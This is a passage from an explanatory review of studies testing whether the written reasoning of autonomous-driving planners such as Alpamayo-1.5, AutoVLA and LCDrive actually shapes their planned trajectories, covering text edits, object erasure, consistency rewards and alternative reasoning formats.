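- **Delete:** remove the text.
- **Dots:** replace it with meaningless symbols of the same length.
- **Swap:** insert the decision from another scene.
- **Rewrite:** have a language model change the decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right.
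- **Negate:** contradict the decision with a fixed template, such as "there is no need to stop".

A planner may react to any change of wording, even a harmless one. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

$$\Delta = d(\text{edited}, \text{original}) - d(\text{paraphrased}, \text{original})$$

The distance *d* is calculated like ADE, but between two paths from the same planner, so it measures change and not error. To get a sense of scale, they also blanked the cameras, which moved the paths by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average. These are the effects of the text edits as a percentage of that shift:

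| Planner and dataset | Delete | Dots | Swap | Rewrite | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

Removing their text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Manalu and colleagues report averages across the two planners of 15.65% for removal and 3.26% for changed meaning. These averages count AutoVLA twice, once per dataset, but weighting the planners equally gives about 14% and 3%.

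The first figure doesn't show that these planners need their reasons, because the shift may just be a reaction to unfamiliar input, as with predictors on emptied roads. A missing text or a row of dots is probably unlike anything the planners received in training. ORION's small response to the meaning of the text is also unsurprising, because its path generator receives a vector from the language model and not the written text.

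Alpamayo-1.5 shows the reverse pattern. Deleting its text had no more effect than paraphrasing it, but changing the text's meaning moved the path by 0.5 to 0.6 metres on average and the endpoint by 1.6 to 2.1 metres. A two-metre shift can put a car in the wrong lane. It looks small as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras only because blanking them is such a drastic change.

The likely explanation is that the sentence Alpamayo-1.5 writes usually agrees with what it would do anyway. Removing the sentence then doesn't change the path, but replacing it with a false one can. For example, if Alpamayo-1.5 writes that it is slowing down for a pedestrian, in a typical scene the car would have slowed down without the sentence.

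The distance measure has two weaknesses. Subtracting the paraphrase effect can make the effect of meaning look too small. Suppose that new wording alone moves the endpoint 0.4 metres forward, and the new meaning moves it 0.3 metres sideways. The total shift is

$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.5$$

and subtracting 0.4 leaves only 0.1 metres for a change in meaning that really caused 0.3. The measure also has no direction. If an edit changes "nudge right" to "nudge left" and the car brakes instead, the distance grows just as it would if the car had gone left. So the figures for Alpamayo-1.5 show that meaning affects its path, but not that the path follows the text.

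A more basic objection is that a good planner shouldn't always follow edited text. If a pedestrian is on the crossing and someone inserts a sentence saying the way is clear, a planner that relies on its cameras instead is safer. Its original sentence, "stopping for the pedestrian", could still be true, because the pedestrian may have caused both the sentence and the braking. In that case the text is an accurate report but not a step in the decision, and editing it can't show whether the report is accurate.

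### Removing the object from the picture

Manalu and colleagues instead tested the reports by editing the images. They erased an object that the planner had named as relevant, such as a stopped truck, from every camera view, along with its shadow and reflections. They used the erasing tool that five people had rated highest of three, with an average of 4.6 out of 5. They prepared scenes for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. The planner then produced a new text and path for each edited scene.

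None of the new texts described the missing object as still present or relevant, so the texts do depend on the images, which is a modest but necessary condition for a truthful report. The paths did not always match the new texts. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original explanation was that it was nudging right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane. With the truck gone, its new explanation was that it was nudging left because a vehicle was entering from the right. The path stayed almost the same, so neither reason can have had much effect on it.

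This is a fairer test than inserting a false sentence because the planner's text and images no longer conflict. The paper gives examples of such mismatches but doesn't report how often they occur.

It is also the better way to test a stated cause. The text edits changed the decision, sometimes together with the cause, but never the cause alone. Changing only the cause, from "slow down for the pedestrian" to "slow down for the red light", might leave the path unchanged even in a planner that uses its text, because both call for braking. Tang and colleagues similarly point out that "rubbish bin" and "stalled car" have little in common as words, but a driver has to steer around both objects in the same way.

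### Left in the text, right on the road

In another test, which required no edits, the researchers took scenes in which the planner had written that it would go left or right and checked whether its path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM and in 66 of 74 from PhysicalAI-AV. The figures were only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about what chance would give. The median endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were one centimetre apart, compared with seven metres for AutoVLA on DriveLM.

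The endpoint is a poor test of a small nudge on a curved road. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s on a road that bends gently to the left, with a radius of 500 metres. After six seconds it has gone 60 metres, and the lane has shifted to the left of the car's original heading by about

$$\frac{60^2}{2 \times 500} = 3.6 \text{ metres}$$

If the car nudges half a metre to the right within its lane, as described in its text, it still ends up 3.1 metres to the left of where it was initially pointing, so a path measured from that heading would count as contradicting the text. A car that nudges around a parked van may also be back in the middle of its lane after six seconds, so its endpoint would not show the nudge.

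The seven-metre gap suggests that many of AutoVLA's statements were about turns, for which the endpoint works well. The published examples from Alpamayo-1.5 are about nudges. The difference between 93% and 46% may therefore be due more to the manoeuvres than to the planners. A better test would measure the car's position relative to the centre of its lane as it passes the obstacle.

A planner's text and path can agree even if the text didn't influence the path. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left can produce both a sentence about turning left and a path that turns left. Its paths agreed with its texts in about nine out of ten scenes, but changing the meaning of those texts hardly moved the paths. Someone who judged planners by agreement alone would conclude that AutoVLA is the one that acts on its reasons.

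### Causal questions and a conflicting result

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether driving models can identify what matters in a scene. It divides the visible things in nuScenes scenes into three groups. Removing an active one, such as a green light, would change the car's behaviour. A dormant one, such as a pedestrian who might step off the kerb, makes no difference now but could within half a second. A distractor, such as a parked car well out of the way, has no plausible influence.

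Claude Opus 4.6 drafted these classifications, and human reviewers corrected them in 46% of the scenes. The benchmark has 7,285 questions based on the classifications, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. Ten driving models and three general vision-language models answered the questions. The best score was 70.6%, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Four models did worse than guessing, partly because an answer in the wrong format counted as wrong.

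The best model was Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model not trained specifically to output driving paths. Alpamayo-1.5, whose language model comes from the same family, scored 36.9%.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and path error was −0.1. UniDrive-VLA had the lowest path error, 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions. Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are statistically decoupled. But with so few models, a correlation of −0.1 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to +0.5, so a fairly strong relationship in either direction is still possible. Even a correlation of exactly zero wouldn't settle whether the stated reasons determine the trajectory, because a planner could follow its own text perfectly and still have a high path error if the text was wrong.

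In another, more direct test, the researchers described a change to the scene in words, such as a light turning red, and asked for a new path. ORION returned practically the same path in 98.7% of cases and RecogDrive in 89.0%. WiseAD did best, clearly changing its path in the right direction in 48.7% of cases. But the cameras still showed the original scene, so the planners again received conflicting words and images.

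Chembu and colleagues also replaced the reasons given by four models in a single scene, in which the car accelerates through a green light. The five replacement texts called for caution, emergency braking, fast acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. None visibly changed Alpamayo-1.5's path, even when the researchers hid the images and the car's past motion, leaving the inserted text as the only information about the scene. OpenREAD, another driving model, began to respond to the text once the images were hidden.

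One study describes the reasoning as functionally decorative. For Alpamayo-1.5, this conflicts with Manalu and colleagues' finding that changing the meaning of the reasoning clearly affected the trajectory. In both studies, removing the reasoning text made little difference.

A single scene is weaker evidence than the 349 driving events that Manalu and colleagues used. An average shift of 0.6 metres could come from large changes in some scenes and none in others, and the images of an open junction with a green light may already make the right path clear. That doesn't explain why the text had no effect when the images were hidden. The inserted text may never have reached the part of the model that computes the path. Manalu and colleagues guarded against this kind of problem by first feeding each planner its own unedited text through the same channel. Their finding is the more reliable of the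 two, although repeating both experiments on the same scenes would be useful.

### Rewards for matching text and path

The most direct fix is to reward a planner during training when its path matches its text, as NVIDIA did. The match score rose, but a planner can earn this reward whether or not its text determines its path. Suppose planner C writes "stop" or "go" and then follows what it wrote. Planner D chooses its path from the images alone, but first uses the same images to predict that choice and writes down the prediction. Both planners' paths match their text in every scene, so they receive the same reward. If somebody changes the text from "go" to "stop", planner C stops but planner D still goes.

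Comparing the two Alpamayo planners is the closest thing to an intervention test of this reward. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 had no reinforcement learning, while Alpamayo-1.5 did. The effect of swapping the decision was 2% of the camera effect in Alpamayo-R1 and 14% in Alpamayo-1.5, and the effect of negating it rose from 3% to 18%. This suggests that the training made the planner somewhat more like planner C.

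The improvement may have another cause, however. Manalu and colleagues write that the two planners differ only in this last stage of training, but NVIDIA also describes Alpamayo-1.5 as having a newer language model. The reward also had several parts, so the improvement can't be attributed to the match score alone. Agreement on left and right didn't improve, though that test may be of limited value for nudges.

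Chembu and colleagues suspect that the consistency reward ties the text to ordinary driving and discourages correct reasoning about unusual situations. They compared driving models with general models from the same families on their causal questions. OpenREAD, whose training separately rewarded correct answers, scored 2.3 percentage points lower than its general counterpart. RecogDrive, whose language model stayed frozen during reinforcement learning, scored 8.7 points lower, and Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 points lower.

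The evidence for this is weak. It comes from three models that differ in many other ways, and nobody retrained any of them with a different reward. RecogDrive also uses an earlier version of the general model it was compared with. Wrongly formatted answers may explain part of Alpamayo-1.5's low score.

Rewarding better descriptions did not repair the connection in DriveMind. Song and colleagues gave two models a reward for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and road users that mattered:

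$$R = \frac{\text{relevant things mentioned}}{\text{all relevant things}}$$

Both models learned to mention more than 70% of them on average. When the researchers added the false sideways velocity, one model's endpoint still moved by 5.8 metres, compared with 5.9 metres without this reward. The other model's endpoint moved by 4.4 metres. The texts now described the scene better, but the paths still depended heavily on the motion data.

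Song and colleagues propose a different kind of training for future work. One part would keep the text input the same while changing the images and the correct path, so that the planner can't succeed without using the images. The other would pair a scene with motion data from a different scene and penalise the planner for following the path that matches that data. Neither part directly rewards the planner for making the path follow the written reason, so the reason might still have no influence on the path.

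### Short codes instead of sentences

XPeng's *XCoT-VLA* (2026) replaces the sentence with two to six codes from a fixed list, such as DECELERATE, LEFT_TURN_PREPARE or RED_LIGHT_HOLD. The labels come from about 3.6 million recorded moments. For most of these moments, a program works out what the car did from its recorded path. Several vision-language models then generate possible reasons, and the program picks the one with the most agreement across models and translates it into codes.

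On lane changes, the sideways error after six seconds was 1.62 metres without reasons, 0.77 metres with full sentences and 0.65 metres with the codes. On ordinary driving, full sentences made the sideways error slightly worse, while the codes reduced it from 0.74 to 0.58 metres. XPeng's planner has 83 milliseconds per update, and XPeng estimates that the reasoning takes at most 66 milliseconds with six codes and about 280 to 310 milliseconds with an 80-token text.

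The design encourages the path generator to use the codes. During training, the generator receives the correct codes, which the program derived partly from the car's future movement, so they contain information about the path that the images may lack. A generator that used them would have lower errors. But it also receives the images, the route and the car's motion, and *XCoT-VLA* reports no experiment that changes a code to test whether the path changes. The lower error therefore doesn't establish that the path follows the codes. The paper also describes a second training stage that would reward codes leading to good paths, but reports no results for it.

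The test would be easier to run on these labels than on sentences. A researcher could replace DECELERATE with KEEP_SPEED and check whether the planned speed rises, without having to separate the effects of meaning and wording. Testing the causes would still be hard because RED_LIGHT_HOLD and HAZARD_YIELD can both lead to a stop, so swapping them might not change the path even if the generator uses them.

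### Reasoning in movements

Tan, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give up words altogether. Their planner, LCDrive, considers a possible movement and its consequences before choosing a path:

1. It proposes its own movement for the next second as ten symbols, each standing for one of 1,024 small changes in position and heading.
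2. It predicts vectors that represent where nearby road users would then be, as seen from the car.
3. It repeats these steps for later seconds, and by default does all of this for two alternative plans.
4. It outputs the final path for 6.4 seconds, using the same 1,024 symbols as the proposals.

The proposals and the final path use the same symbols, so a developer could plot a proposal and compare it directly with the path, without translating a phrase like "nudge left" into metres. The predicted vectors are harder to read, and neither kind of symbol includes a reason why one plan is better than another.

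Tan and colleagues report that LCDrive produces better paths than versions with written reasoning or no reasoning, and runs faster than those with written reasoning. These comparisons don't show whether the final path depends on the proposals, because the extra training on other road users' movements could have improved the planner even if the path made little use of them. Reinforcement learning doesn't show this either, because its reward is the negative ADE of the final path. The direct test would be to replace the proposals and predicted vectors with those from another scene, and measure how far the path moves and in which direction.

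The predicted consequences also don't account for how other road users would react to the car's proposed movement. To create the training targets, the researchers took the recorded movements of the other road users and recalculated their positions relative to the car's proposed position. At the junction with the oncoming car, LCDrive would therefore learn that the other driver does the same thing whether the self-driving car brakes or drives on. If braking opened a gap that made her turn, the planner's reasoning would leave out that important consequence.

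### From a car's own path to other people's

LC-LLM, the lane-change forecaster, outputs its reasons and predicted positions in one sequence, much as AutoVLA does. AutoVLA's results therefore make it plausible that LC-LLM's positions depend only weakly on the meaning of its text. The percentages can't be applied to LC-LLM, since they varied widely even among four planners.

Forecasting models could also use the shortcut that Song and colleagues found. LC-LLM and CoT-Drive both receive the target's past motion, and the predictors that Makansi and colleagues tested on road and pedestrian data relied on little besides past motion.

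Text could be more useful to a forecaster than to a planner. A planner is usually given its route, so a sentence about turning left may add nothing. A forecaster has to infer where another driver is going. If its language model inferred her intention from the scene, the sentence could contain information that the rest of the network had not extracted. The same tests would be needed to show whether the network uses that information.

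Those tests would be easier to run on a forecaster than on a planner. For LC-LLM, a researcher could change the stated intention from "change left" to "keep lane" and check whether the predicted positions stay in the lane. To test a stated cause, such as a slow truck ahead, she could delete the truck from the list of vehicles, which is easier than erasing it from camera images. If the model still predicted a lane change, the truck was probably not the reason for the prediction.

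Even if the tests showed that the forecast depended on the truck and on the sentence about overtaking it, that would explain only why the model made the forecast. The driver may be moving left for a different reason, such as an exit on that side.
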